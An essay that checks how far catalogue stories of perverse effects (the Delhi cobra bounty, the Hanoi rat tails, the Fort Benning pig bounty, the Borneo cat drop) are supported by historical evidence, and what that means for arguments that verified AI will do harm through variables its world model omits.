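# Selection bias and doubtful stories in catalogues of unintended consequences

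## What catalogues of unintended consequences are used to argue

An unintended consequence is an effect of an action that formed no part of the action's aim. It may be good or bad, and the people acting may or may not have seen it coming. Economists, political writers and ecologists have long collected the bad ones, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. A catalogue of unintended consequences is a collection of this sort, whose compiler chose each case because it shows an intervention with a harmful side effect. The following entries are typical, in the form in which they usually circulate:

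- British officials in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it.
- In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid one cent per dead rat, with the tail as evidence. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.
- In the 1860s the US Congress paid the builders of the first transcontinental railroad by the mile, and the Union Pacific company added an unnecessary bend to its route.
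- Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in its fields. The toads spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators.
- From 2005 a United Nations carbon-credit scheme rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that arises as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Factories made more refrigerant so as to have more HFC-23 to destroy.
- In 2021 Congress passed strict rules to keep traces of sesame, an allergen, out of other foods. Many companies found it cheaper to add sesame to their recipes and declare it on the label.

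Writers use entries like these to draw conclusions about interventions in general. The online essay *Goodhart's Law, the Cobra Effect, and Unintended Consequences* describes the cobra story as "probably apocryphal" but still concludes that such things happen "all the time in real life", citing a long list on Wikipedia. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* counts Adam Smith's invisible hand as a welcome unintended consequence but treats the perverse effects of legislation and regulation as the usual lesson. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, extends the argument to AI, saying that optimizing metrics without thought can lead to grave harms and that most current AI methods optimize metrics. But a list of failures doesn't show how many bounties, subsidies and targets worked as planned.

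### Unintended, unanticipated and perverse effects

Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist, gave the subject much of its vocabulary in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton considered only purposive action, meaning conduct in which someone with a motive chooses between alternatives, and counted as consequences only what would not have happened without the action. Merton stressed that unforeseen results need not be undesirable. The paper traced them to ignorance; error, such as repeating a habit that worked under other conditions; an interest so pressing that the actor ignores everything beyond the immediate result; basic values that require an action whatever follows; and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Merton also named two difficulties in studying such cases, and both apply to every entry in a catalogue. The first is showing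 that the action caused the effect. The second is finding out what the actor really wanted, since people often supply a purpose afterwards.

Later writers came to use "unintended" where Merton had used "unanticipated", though the words differ in meaning. An unintended effect is one the actor did not aim for, even if everyone expected it. An oncologist who prescribes chemotherapy, for example, expects the patient's hair to fall out but does not want it to. An unanticipated effect is one the actor did not foresee. When Pfizer's researchers tested sildenafil as an angina drug in the early 1990s, they did not expect volunteers to report erections, an effect that went on to make the company a great deal of money. A perverse effect worsens the problem the actor set out to solve. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, gives an example from the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard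 Pildes. Enrolling staff automatically in a pension plan raises the number of savers. But if the default contribution is low, say 3% of pay, people who would have picked a higher rate may stay at the default, and total saving can fall.

These definitions separate the cases above. As usually told, the cobra, rat, refrigerant and sesame stories describe perverse effects. The railroad bend was plain waste, since Congress paid too much but still got its railroad. The toads did their worst damage to predators that had nothing to do with sugar. That case involves an omitted variable, a quantity that the intervention affects but its designers' model leaves out. The Hanoi officials considered rats from the start but chose a bad measure of them. A better measure might have saved the bounty, but a better count of beetles would not have protected the predators.

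### Hirschman on the perversity thesis

Political arguments from perverse effects have a long history, which the economist Albert O. Hirschman traced. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he gave the name "perversity thesis" to the claim that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. This claim is stronger than a complaint about cost, disappointing results or side effects. He also described a futility thesis (the reform will change nothing) and a jeopardy thesis (the reform will endanger some earlier gain).

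Hirschman argues that the perversity thesis appeals to opponents of a popular reform because they can share its goal and predict that the reform will achieve the opposite. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy. A century later, Gustave Le Bon expected laws for equality and liberty to lead to rule by bureaucrats, and Herbert Spencer accused legislators of adding to the suffering they meant to relieve. Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief bred poverty, and Charles Murray said the same of American welfare in 1984: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer simulation, reached a similar conclusion in 1971 from models of social systems, which Hirschman regarded as the old doctrine in technical language.

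Hirschman did not deny that perverse effects occur, but he argued in the 1991 book, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that they are unlikely to exist "to anything like the extent that it is claimed". The lecture gives the reasons. Welcome side effects attract little attention because nobody has to fix them. Policies with hardly any side effects also go unnoticed, such as disability benefits, which people do not blind themselves to get. Where a side effect does work against the aim, it usually leaves some gain. Seat belts, for example, make some drivers careless but still reduce deaths overall. Governments also make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so officials have a good chance of noticing and correcting a tendency to backfire.

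Hirschman also gave the example of Law 200, a land reform that Colombia passed in 1936 to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had instead led landowners to evict their tenants. Hirschman went through the historical record for a 1963 book and concluded that the commentators had defamed the law, and that it had produced several useful results. But he offers only one re-examined reform and some reasons for expecting perverse effects to be uncommon, with no count of how often they occur. The point about correction in small steps is also weakest for irreversible actions, such as introducing a toad species.

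Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, found that since Hirschman wrote, American opponents of regulation have increasingly spoken of "unintended consequences" when they meant perverse ones. The phrase appeared in public statements fewer than a hundred times per Congress up to the 1990s, and more than a thousand times in each of the Congresses of 2007–2008 and 2009–2010. These are raw counts from an online archive. Members of both parties used the phrase, but Faust judged that conservatives and business representatives used it most consistently, against progressive reforms. In the debates over the credit card law of 2009, opponents warned of a specific unintended consequence, that credit would become more expensive and harder to get for the borrowers whom the law's supporters wanted to protect. An effect that critics can predict is hardly unanticipated, and legislators who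 have heard the warning can weigh it when they decide.

Sunstein finds such arguments on the left too, and considers them often speculative. None of this refutes any particular claim that a policy backfires. Hirschman later admitted this, and the Mises Review, a libertarian journal of book reviews, quoted his admission against his whole project. Such claims can be true. Researchers in Sunstein's own field tested nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing the price much, and found that some work very well, some do nothing and a few backfire. The political history is a reason to check each story before relying on it, because people had motives for telling it other than its truth.

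### Verified AI and the limits of its world model

Engineers of verified AI want to prove that a system is correct, while others rely on testing. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines the goal as AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. The approach comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a chip or program meets its specification.

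It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically the AI system's surroundings and how the system's outputs change them. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that takes both, along with a description of the AI system, and searches for a proof that no behaviour the world model allows will violate the specification. If it finds one, it can issue a certificate that other people can check. If the specification can be violated, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation. Some versions aim to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of proving that none can happen.

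Suppose a controller operates the gates of a dam. The world model has variables for the water level, the inflow and the position of the gates. The specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam, and the verifier proves that it will for every inflow up to some maximum. But the gates release water from the bottom of the reservoir, which is so cold that it kills fish downstream. The proof is still correct, because temperature is not a variable in the model and so neither the specification nor the proof covers it.

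Sediment would cause a different problem. As mud settles in the reservoir, it leaves less room for water, so the same inflow raises the level further than the model predicts. The guarantee about the water level can then fail because the real dam behaves in ways the model excludes.

Let *x* stand for the variables in the model and *u* for everything else. The verifier proves that a condition φ(*x*) holds on every path of *x* that the model permits. The condition does not cover harm in *u* (the cold water), and changes in *u* may push *x* off the permitted paths (the mud). Engineers can guard against the mud by making the model permissive enough to cover more behaviour than will ever occur. Seshia and colleagues warn that for something like a car in rush-hour traffic, this is likely to produce too many false alarms to be useful, and that it may be impossible even to define all the variables.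 A more permissive model of the water level would still not account for harm to the fish.

A bound on risk has the same limitation. Suppose the proof caps the chance of serious harm at ε if the model includes everything that matters, and let δ be the chance that it doesn't. The overall chance of serious harm is then at most ε + δ, and a better proof reduces only ε.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, deliberately produced a harmful omission in a game. Language models wrote the rules of games as computer programs, and a planner used those programs to search for good moves. One small board game had an extra tiebreak rule that decided the result by the remaining pieces if play reached a move limit. The tiebreak settled 2.5% of games between random players and about half of those between competent ones. A version of the rules without it could score perfectly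 when checked on randomly played games, and was right about more than 98% of positions in competent play. Over 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, the planner using this version lost 1.6 games for every one it won. It scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% in an equal match.

"Verified" in that title means that the program passed a sampling test, which is much weaker than a proof. If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, a test of *N* games misses it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 2.5%, a test of 20 games would miss the tiebreak about 60% of the time, and a test of 200 games less than 1% of the time. Aguilar Martín designed the game to have this flaw, and found no such gap in small games with complete rules. The experiment establishes that an accurate model can fail where it matters most, but not how often real models fail in this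 way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey covering 163 works, makes the more general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe.

### The argument in four premises

Every model leaves out nearly everything, and most of the omissions are harmless. A critic who expects verified AI to do damage through an omitted variable therefore needs some reason to think that δ is large, and the record of past interventions seems to supply one. Writers tend to leave the steps implicit. Written out, they are:

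1. The cases in the catalogue happened as their tellers say.
2. Those cases represent optimized interventions in general, that is, actions or systems that someone steers toward an explicit, measured target.
3. Serious side effects are therefore common among optimized interventions.
4. What held for those interventions holds for verified AI.

It would follow that a verified AI system is likely to do serious harm through something its world model omits, however sound the proof.

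The claim that serious side effects are common is partly a conclusion drawn from the catalogued cases, so it depends on those cases being accurate and representative. But a researcher can also test it directly by taking every intervention of some kind, including the harmless ones, and calculating the share that went badly wrong. This share, the base rate, could be high even if half the famous stories are false, or low even if all of them are true.

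The catalogue can also be used to argue more modestly that hitting a target does not guarantee a good result. One well-documented case is enough to show this. Engineers of verified AI need not disagree, and Seshia and colleagues list the difficulty of modelling the environment as the first of their challenges. The four-premise argument claims more, because its conclusion is a probability.

The strength of the argument also depends on how closely verified AI resembles a rat bounty or a shipment of toads. The designers of a verified system have to write down the variables they rely on, which the officials in Hanoi did not have to do, and outsiders can read the list and object to omissions. But a system that optimizes hard may reach the states its designers failed to model far more often than random testing would suggest, as competent players did with the tiebreak.

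## The Delhi cobra bounty in the historical record

The story of the Delhi cobras gave economists the term "cobra effect", which many writers now apply to any perverse effect. *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, a May 2026 newsletter issue from Consequences, still presents the story as fact. It says that officials grew suspicious of the steady stream of claims and stopped paying, and that many breeders then released their snakes because keeping them cost money. The story combines five claims: the British paid a bounty for cobras in Delhi; people bred cobras to collect it; officials cancelled the bounty because of the fraud; the breeders released their stock; and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, people might have bred snakes without any official finding out, or officials might have cancelled a bounty for another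 reason.

The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue and conservation group, collected many of the relevant documents in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* (2025). The group wants economists to retire the term "cobra effect", which it considers a colonial caricature of Indians. The paper quotes the documents at length and gives archive references, so others can check its work, but some of its conclusions go beyond what the documents show.

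### Snake bounties in Madras, Bangalore and Bengal

British India certainly paid for dead snakes. Officials put deaths from snakebite at about 20,000 a year, and doctors had no effective treatment. Bombay had been offering rewards for more than fifteen years when Madras, a province covering much of southern India, introduced a new one in 1872. It paid two annas (an eighth of a rupee, or threepence in British money) for every venomous snake.

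Few people took part at first. In March 1872, people across the whole province brought in 74 snakes and earned 18 shillings and sixpence. In March 1873, they brought in 425,057 and earned £5,313. Over the year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. Nicholson's *Indian Snakes* (1874) gave the total as 157,290 rupees, which matches at ten rupees to the pound. All the money went to five districts with about a fifth of the province's area, so the total could have been several times larger if the other districts had brought in snakes at the same rate.

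On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. The *Morning Advertiser* reported this in September, drawing on a medical journal. The writer supposed that the government now found snake-killing "too dear", and added that it "was alleged that some of the natives used to breed cobras on purpose". The same sentence casts doubt on the allegation, because the province had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. This is the earliest report of breeding that the Friends of Snakes Society cites.

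The group concludes that the government's concern was clearly financial. The newspaper does not settle this, since its writer was guessing at the motive and may have meant the allegation as a second reason. The terms of the order are better evidence, because it ended payments for every venomous snake except the cobra, and a government that believed in cobra farms would hardly have kept paying for cobras.

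The season makes breeding an unlikely explanation for the jump from 74 snakes to 425,057. Nicholson, who paid out the rewards in Bangalore and examined the snakes, found in early 1874 that the eggs inside female cobras reached full size only around the end of March, when the embryos were barely visible. If the season in Madras was similar, the March 1873 peak came before that year's cobras hatched. Any farmed cobras in it must then have hatched by the previous summer, so people must have started breeding them when hardly anyone was claiming the reward.

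Nicholson is a useful witness because he thought snake bounties absurd. He expected them to turn half the country's labourers into "snake-hunting loafers", and he devoted a chapter to the money they wasted. Between May and September 1873, people in Bangalore claimed rewards for about 1,400 venomous snakes and brought 1,225 of them to him. The authorities cut the reward from eight annas to three because of the expense. The chapter does not mention breeding, although a cobra farm would have been his best argument against bounties. Nicholson did report that Bangalore had spent 500 rupees on dead snakes in 1871, only about 5% of which were venomous. He complained that such schemes had to rely on an office messenger to say which snakes were dangerous. Writers could use this as a true story about an Indian snake bounty, but it shows wasted money rather than an increase in snakes.

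Bengal tried a bounty for six months from November, outside the main snake season, and paid two annas, about an ordinary day's wage. In Howrah, catchers had to deliver the cobras alive to a government station several hours away. Most divisions reported no cobras. The *Friend of India and Statesman* called the experiment an "almost complete failure" in December 1874.

Two years later an English local paper, the *Driffield Times*, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875. It added that some "insinuated" that Hindus had reared nine-tenths of them in their back yards, which would be about 74,000 snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society replies that breeders could not have raised the total so fast, and that a scheme running through the rainy season would collect far more snakes than one outside it. A higher bounty and ordinary hunting could also explain the total. Bengal was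 paying four annas by 1878, twice the rate of the failed trial. In Bancoora, a small district of Lower Bengal, officials had already paid for 44,450 supposedly venomous snakes in about six months of 1869. Nicholson doubted that they were all venomous, but attributed the number to hunting around the government office.

### Breeding as an objection to rewards

In a government resolution of April 1877, officials in Bombay decided against raising the reward for killing snakes, because doing so "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them". They had reviewed the figures for 1876, when people killed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 in neighbouring Satara. Snakes still killed far more people than other animals did. The officials were predicting what people would do, and they cited no snake farm or investigation.

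Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people in those two districts were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that this was "highly improbable", and its journal printed his reply as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). He knew of no cobra that had bred in confinement. He added that two of the local vipers bore live young and would probably have needed a carefully built snake house, and that kraits were uncommon in those districts.

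Phipson also suggested that the rumours arose because people living in the forest often collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the bounty on any venomous young. Some might also have kept a pregnant viper for a short time and claimed the bounty on her young. He saw little or no harm in this and thought officials should encourage the egg collecting.

Collecting wild eggs and handing over the hatched young for the reward would have reduced the number of wild snakes, since many of those eggs would have hatched anyway. A farm that bred from its own adults would not have had this effect. A district officer might still honestly have called the egg collecting breeding, because people were keeping snakes and producing young ones for money.

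The Friends of Snakes Society calls Phipson's reply "unequivocal" and presents it as an expert investigation. It reads more like an informed opinion, because Phipson describes no visits or inquiries in the districts. The group also omits the note's closing comment that district officers frequently mentioned such rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better." The journal that printed the note therefore left the question open. Zoos have since bred cobras, so Phipson's biological argument reflected only what keepers had managed by his day.

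Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office in London and a leading authority on snakebite, dismissed the idea that people would breed snakes for the bounty. In a note of November 1891 he wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", given the time they take to grow. The Home Department in Calcutta sent the note to governments across British India. The Friends of Snakes Society gives his opinion extra weight because he supported bounties. But his support seems a reason to give it less weight, since someone who wanted more rewards had good reason to dismiss an objection to them.

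Fayrer also assumed that only fully grown snakes earned money, whereas Phipson described people claiming rewards for newly hatched ones. Fayrer put a cobra's clutch at twenty to thirty eggs in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India*, a paper he read in London in March 1892. At two annas a head, one clutch would have been worth 40 to 60 annas, or twenty to thirty days' wages at the rate reported from Bengal. In Bombay, where payments in 1889 averaged less than a third of an anna per snake, it would have fetched six to nine annas. Rearing hatchlings could therefore have been profitable in some places if the clerks accepted them, but someone who could find eggs in the wild had little reason to feed adult cobras.

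In the discussion after Fayrer's paper, W. B. Beatson, a surgeon-general who had served in India for thirty years, said that rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. Fayrer answered, "That would not pay." Beatson offered only hearsay in reply: "I have heard that it has been done." He named no place or person. Fayrer repeated at the end that breeding would be far too costly. He thought the real waste was the money paid for harmless snakes.

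Hansard (1907), the record of British parliamentary debates, records a question from a member, Mr Rees, to John Morley, the Secretary of State for India. Rees wanted the Indian government to save the money spent on rewards, in view of their effect in "encouraging professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes". He treated breeding as common knowledge and offered no evidence for it, although the journalist of 1873 had reported it as a doubtful allegation. Morley neither confirmed nor denied the claim. He answered that local governments could offer rewards if they wished, and that the total did not usually exceed £200 a year.

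### Mark Twain, Horst Siebert and the move to Delhi

Twain (1906) told the idea as a joke in *Chapters from My Autobiography*. His wife, troubled by flies at their home in Hartford, thought of paying a man named George for each one he killed, and the children saw a chance to get rich. Twain wrote that any government could have warned her that American wolves, Australian rabbits and Indian snakes multiply once someone pays for their scalps, because "every patriot goes to raising them." His version includes the breeding and the increase in snakes, but it doesn't mention Delhi, the end of the bounty or the release of the snakes.

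The full story seems to date from much later. The oldest printed source that writers cite for the ending, in which the government scraps the reward and the breeders free their snakes, is Christian Schwarz's *NCD Implementation Guide* (1996), a handbook for churches. The German economist Horst Siebert then made the story famous and coined the term "cobra effect" in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book about mistakes in economic policy. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, credits economists, business writers and academics with spreading the story after Siebert's book came out.

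The reports from 1873 to 1907 concern Madras, Bengal, Bombay or India in general. None places the breeding in Delhi or mentions a release. On this evidence, someone added the release to the story between 1907 and 1996. The move to Delhi is harder to date, but the city was part of the standard version by 2019, when the economist Bibek Debroy discussed it in *Cobra skin and rat tails* in The Week. Debroy, who accepts the story of the Hanoi rats, had seen nothing to suggest that the Delhi incident occurred. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned*, a post on the blog Unintended Consequences, reports an unsuccessful search for the original documents and asks readers to send any primary source they know of.

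These doubts come from an economist, a journalist, a blogger and a conservation group; historians have contributed little. *Serpents and Empire*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of a research project on the years 1780 to 1870, calls the colonial state's attempt to exterminate snakes unsuccessful. That failure is consistent with widespread snake farming, but equally consistent with Nicholson's explanation that India had far too many wild snakes for any government to buy. He roughly estimated, from the number people caught, that Bangalore had 1,000 cobras per square mile.

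### How much the missing evidence proves

The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary documentation of a cobra-breeding operation and no record of a prosecution. This is strong evidence against the story only if such breeding would probably have left records.

How much an empty search for records counts against the cobra story depends partly on the detection probability, which is the chance that a harm is noticed and attributed to its cause if it occurs. For a past event, someone must also have written it down, the paper must have survived, and a researcher must have looked in the right place. Let *d* be the chance that all of this happened. A search for genuine records is certain to find nothing if nobody bred cobras, and finds nothing with probability 1 − *d* if people did. An empty search therefore multiplies the odds that people bred cobras by 1 − *d*.

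If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that breeding happened, the effect of an empty search depends on *d*, the chance that the search would have found evidence of it. If *d* is 0.9, the odds of breeding fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If *d* is 0.2, the probability falls only to 44%.

*d* ought to be high for large-scale breeding. The 74,000 home-reared cobras reported in the *Driffield Times* would have required about 3,000 clutches of 25 eggs in a year, even if every egg hatched and survived. Their keepers would have needed space and, unless they sold the cobras at once, a lot of live food. Some keepers would have died of bites. Neighbours could have informed on them, and each claim had to go through an official who was paying out government money.

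Several people at the time also had a motive to produce an example of breeding. The Bombay officials of 1877 were arguing against a higher reward, Rees wanted to end the rewards, and Nicholson wrote a chapter against them. A single raided farm or convicted breeder would have helped their case, but none of them named one. Neither did Beatson when Fayrer contradicted him to his face. Their failure to give an example is stronger evidence against large-scale breeding than a modern search of the archives, because they could have asked the officials who paid the rewards.

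The missing records are much weaker evidence against small-scale breeding. A family that reared a few dozen snakes behind its house would have left little trace, and an official who noticed might not have objected, just as Phipson did not object to people hatching eggs. The Friends of Snakes Society has not searched widely enough to rule this out. It lists thirteen nineteenth-century sources, all in English, and nine of them are newspaper reports. None are court records, district treasury accounts or files from the Delhi administration.

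The group also argues that the rumour came from colonial prejudice, since nobody accused Indians of breeding tigers or wolves for the bounties on those animals. The 1876 report is openly racist, and prejudice probably helped the rumour spread. But an unprejudiced official would also have suspected snake breeding first, because a snake is easier to hide than a tiger and a cobra lays eggs by the dozen.

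### What remains of the five claims

The Delhi story as a whole is an apocryphal case, meaning a story told as fact without adequate known contemporary evidence. The evidence is weaker for some parts of the story than for others.

A bounty in Delhi is quite possible. The city belonged to the province of Punjab from 1858, and a list that Fayrer published in 1878 gives the province's bounty as two annas per snake. The Punjab government paid about 8,200 rupees for 68,501 snakes in 1889 and 4,313 rupees for 29,941 in 1890. However, no known document describes a special bounty on cobras in Delhi itself.

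Small-scale breeding is possible, and Phipson's account of the egg collectors makes something close to it likely. No evidence supports large-scale breeding, which is improbable given that so many interested people failed to point to a case.

The claim that officials cancelled the bounty because of fraud is false for the programmes whose history is known. Madras reduced its reward in 1873 but kept paying for cobras. Officials in Bombay cited the fear that people would breed snakes as a reason not to pay more, but they were still paying for over 400,000 snakes a year in 1890. Rewards did decline in some places. Madras spent 49 rupees on them in 1889 and nothing in 1890. Fayrer complained in 1892 that the authorities now preferred clearing the jungle around villages to paying for snakes, but he did not give fraud as their reason. Local governments could still offer rewards in 1907. No evidence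 supports a cancellation in Delhi, though one could have happened without leaving a known record.

The claim that people released their cobras is also unsupported. A release would have made little sense after the Madras order, since anyone there with a stock of cobras could still have sold them to the government at half the old price. The claim depends on a bounty that ended suddenly and completely, and no known document describes such an ending.

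There is no evidence that Delhi ended up with more cobras, because nobody counted them before or after a bounty. The population would have grown only if the farmed snakes that survived their release outnumbered the wild ones that hunters had killed and natural breeding had not replaced. Snakebite deaths are the nearest thing to a measurement, and the figures for Madras do not suggest a surge. The province reported 2,192 deaths in 1869, before the two-anna bounty, and 1,424 in 1890, when it paid for no snakes. These figures are poor, since Nicholson thought that many suspicious deaths were explained as snakebite, and Madras is at the other end of India from Delhi.

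## Telling documented cases from legends

The argument from catalogues starts from the premise that the cases happened as their tellers say. The cobra story turned out to combine five claims, some much better supported than others, and other famous cases come apart in the same way. Four questions help to grade them:

1. Did anyone record the event at the time?
2. Do at least two sources report it without relying on each other?
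3. Did anyone measure the thing that supposedly got worse, before and after?
4. Does any evidence show that the intervention caused the change, such as a comparison with similar places that went without it?

The four questions apply to each claim separately. A city's accounts may show that it paid for rats without showing whether the number of rats increased. A hundred websites that copied one book count as one source. The claim that an intervention made its own problem worse needs a yes to all four questions, because it implies both that the problem was measured and that the intervention caused the change.

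### The Hanoi rats

Michael Vann, an American historian of colonial Vietnam, came across the Hanoi bounty by accident in 1995. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that he was working in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence and ordered files with odd titles to relieve the boredom. One, called "Destruction of Animals in the City", held about a hundred identical forms giving the number of rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The totals began at a few hundred, often ran between 7,000 and 14,000, and passed 20,000 on the worst day. They then fell to a few thousand, a few hundred, a few dozen and finally none, and nothing in the file explained the figures.

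No comparable record is known for Delhi. The Hanoi clerks filled in these forms day by day and had no theory of incentives to defend. Vann had no such theory either, and had never heard the phrase "perverse incentives" until the producers of *Freakonomics* telephoned him in 2012. But the city paid for tails, so a rat recorded as killed may have been alive without its tail, or may have come from another town.

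Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he pieced together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. Brown rats had settled in the new French sewers, and health officials feared they would spread plague, which was moving along shipping and rail routes from southern China. Sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered the public a bounty. Officials asked for tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, they noticed live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. They investigated and found villagers farming rats, as well as a trade that brought tails to the city from all over northern Vietnam.

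The tailless rats are good evidence of fraud, since it is hard to think of another reason why many rats would lose their tails at once. The evidence for rat farms is weaker. Vann does not name the document that reports them in either interview or say how many there were, and he cites no Vietnamese witness. The information came from the French authorities, who had run the bounty and could have blamed its failure on cheating villagers. But officials would gain little by inventing proof that the public had fooled them for three months. The farms probably existed, but their size is unknown.

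The timing also means that farming could have mattered only towards the end of the bounty. Brown rats carry their young for about three weeks and take two or three months to mature. The daily totals of tails reached the thousands soon after the bounty began, too early for anyone to have bred so many rats. Most of those tails must have come from rats that people caught in the city or brought in from elsewhere.

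Nobody counted Hanoi's living rats, so no measurement supports the usual moral that the bounty left the city with more of them. Rats released without their tails could breed, but they would have bred without the bounty too. Only farmed rats that escaped, or live rats that traders brought into the city, would have added to the problem. The bounty forms look like a record of success but may include a great deal of fraud, which would have wasted money without necessarily increasing the number of rats.

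### The Fort Benning pigs

A century later the US Army ran a bounty that scientists were able to measure. At Fort Benning, a training base of 737 square kilometres in Georgia and Alabama, wild pigs ate protected tortoises and got in the way of exercises. In June 2007 the base began paying $25 for each pig's tail, and in January 2008 it raised the price to $40. During the programme, the Fox News article *Major Pig Czar Seeks Out, Destroys Fort Benning's Feral Hogs* quoted a hunter who could not remember so many pigs in 17 years there. Popular versions of the story add that some people bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army at a profit.

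Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams were already photographing pigs on the base for another project when the bounty began (*Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, 2017). They set automatic cameras at baited sites in two study areas and estimated the number of pigs from repeated counts. When one family group turned up at two sites, they removed the duplicate. Between the summer of 2007 and February 2008, density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre in the southern area (about 130%) and from 1.58 to 1.95 in the northern area (23%). The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last surveys are far apart in the south but overlap heavily in the north, so the northern population may not have grown at all.

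The base paid bounties on 1,138 pigs. The programme cost $57,296, including $16,346 for bait, or about $50 per pig. Hunters had already been killing an average of 939 pigs a year without a bounty, and the population had stayed fairly stable. So the programme failed in its goal of eradicating the pigs.

It is harder to say whether the bounty made the problem worse. Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest two ways it may have helped the pigs. Participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait, and well-fed sows have more young. Hunters also liked to shoot big males, although the number of sows largely determines how fast a pig population grows. The researchers offered these explanations as hypotheses and did not investigate fraud at Fort Benning, but retellings often present the explanations, rather than fraud, as the study's findings.

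Shooting males can explain why the hunt failed to reduce the population, but it would not make the population grow. Bait could. The best evidence for the bait hypothesis is that density rose much less in the northern area, where the base did not allow hunters to use bait. Yet the number of young per adult female roughly tripled in both areas, from 1.06 to 3.38 in the south and from 1.00 to 2.91 in the north. Those ratios are imprecise, because each survey covered at most a dozen family groups. If they are roughly right, the northern pigs were getting food from something other than the hunters' bait.

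Two things other than the bounty may explain the increase in pigs. A severe drought was easing, and the oaks produced an unusually large crop of acorns in the autumn of 2007. The southern population had also started from a low density, 2.74 in 2006, so part of the increase may have been recovery. The Army's bounty covered every part of the base that hunters could use, which left no area without one for comparison, so the pigs might have multiplied just as fast without it.

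### The cats of Borneo

The third story is about a malaria campaign. In the full version, the World Health Organization (WHO) sprayed houses in Borneo with the insecticide DDT to kill mosquitoes. The spray also killed a wasp that kept caterpillar numbers down, and the caterpillars ate the thatched roofs until they fell in. Geckos ate the poisoned insects, cats ate the geckos and died, and rats overran the villages. Finally the British Royal Air Force (RAF) parachuted in new cats.

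The ending is the best documented part of the story, although it sounds like the invented part. The blog RattleBag and Rhubarb obtained the squadron's operations record from the British Ministry of Defence. On 13 March 1960 Flying Officer Nimmo and his crew flew from Singapore to Bario, a remote settlement in the highlands of Sarawak, then a British colony in the north-west of the island. They dropped 7,000 pounds of stores, including more than 20 cats to fight the rats that were threatening the crops. Ho (2024), in *It's a Cat's Life*, found reports of the same flight in the Singapore newspapers, which gave the number of cats as 23. An appeal for 30 had gone out in Kuching, the colonial capital. A month later the people of Bario sent word that they had "no more trouble with rats and mice".

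Ho's account of the newspapers and the published extracts from the squadron's record both give rats in the rice as the reason for the flight, and neither mentions DDT. A request for cats also does not imply that something had killed the previous ones. The RAF sent a cat to a jungle fort in Malaya in 1953 because rats were eating the rations, and it tested cat parachutes the next year for another fort with the same problem. In 1965 five cats were flown to Australian troops in Sarawak, and the rats killed all five.

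Some contemporary evidence supports blaming the spray. Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop*, a reprinted newspaper column from 2014, quotes a 1959 WHO field report that described field rats as a greater menace than usual, "partly as a result of anti-malarial spraying which ...". WHO staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in their own programme. But "partly" leaves room for other causes, and the column gives no count of cats or rats. In *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs*, a history of the dispute over DDT, O'Shaughnessy (2008) writes only that the spraying "allegedly" poisoned cats in some areas.

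There is little doubt that insecticide could kill cats. Borneo History mentions reports from several countries of cats that shook, sickened for a few days and died, and laboratory tests that found enough insecticide in their bodies to kill them. *Op Cat Drop*, from Forces News, says people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca called the sprayers *los matagatos*, the cat killers. In both accounts, the cats swallowed the poison by licking it off their fur or paws rather than by eating poisoned geckos.

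The damage to roofs also has a documented origin. Cheng (1963), in *Deterioration of thatch roofs by moth larvae after house spraying*, reported it from a malaria programme in North Borneo, then a separate British colony and now the Malaysian state of Sabah. Borneo History places the caterpillars among the people of the Bario highlands. The same thing may have happened in both places, or someone may have joined two events from different parts of the island. Forces News similarly joins separate events when it introduces the Bario flight with a 1962 *New York Times* sentence about American DDT, dead cats and Communist agitation in the "central lowlands". That description fits South Vietnam, where the reporter, Homer Bigart, was covering the war that year, far better than it fits the highlands of a British colony.

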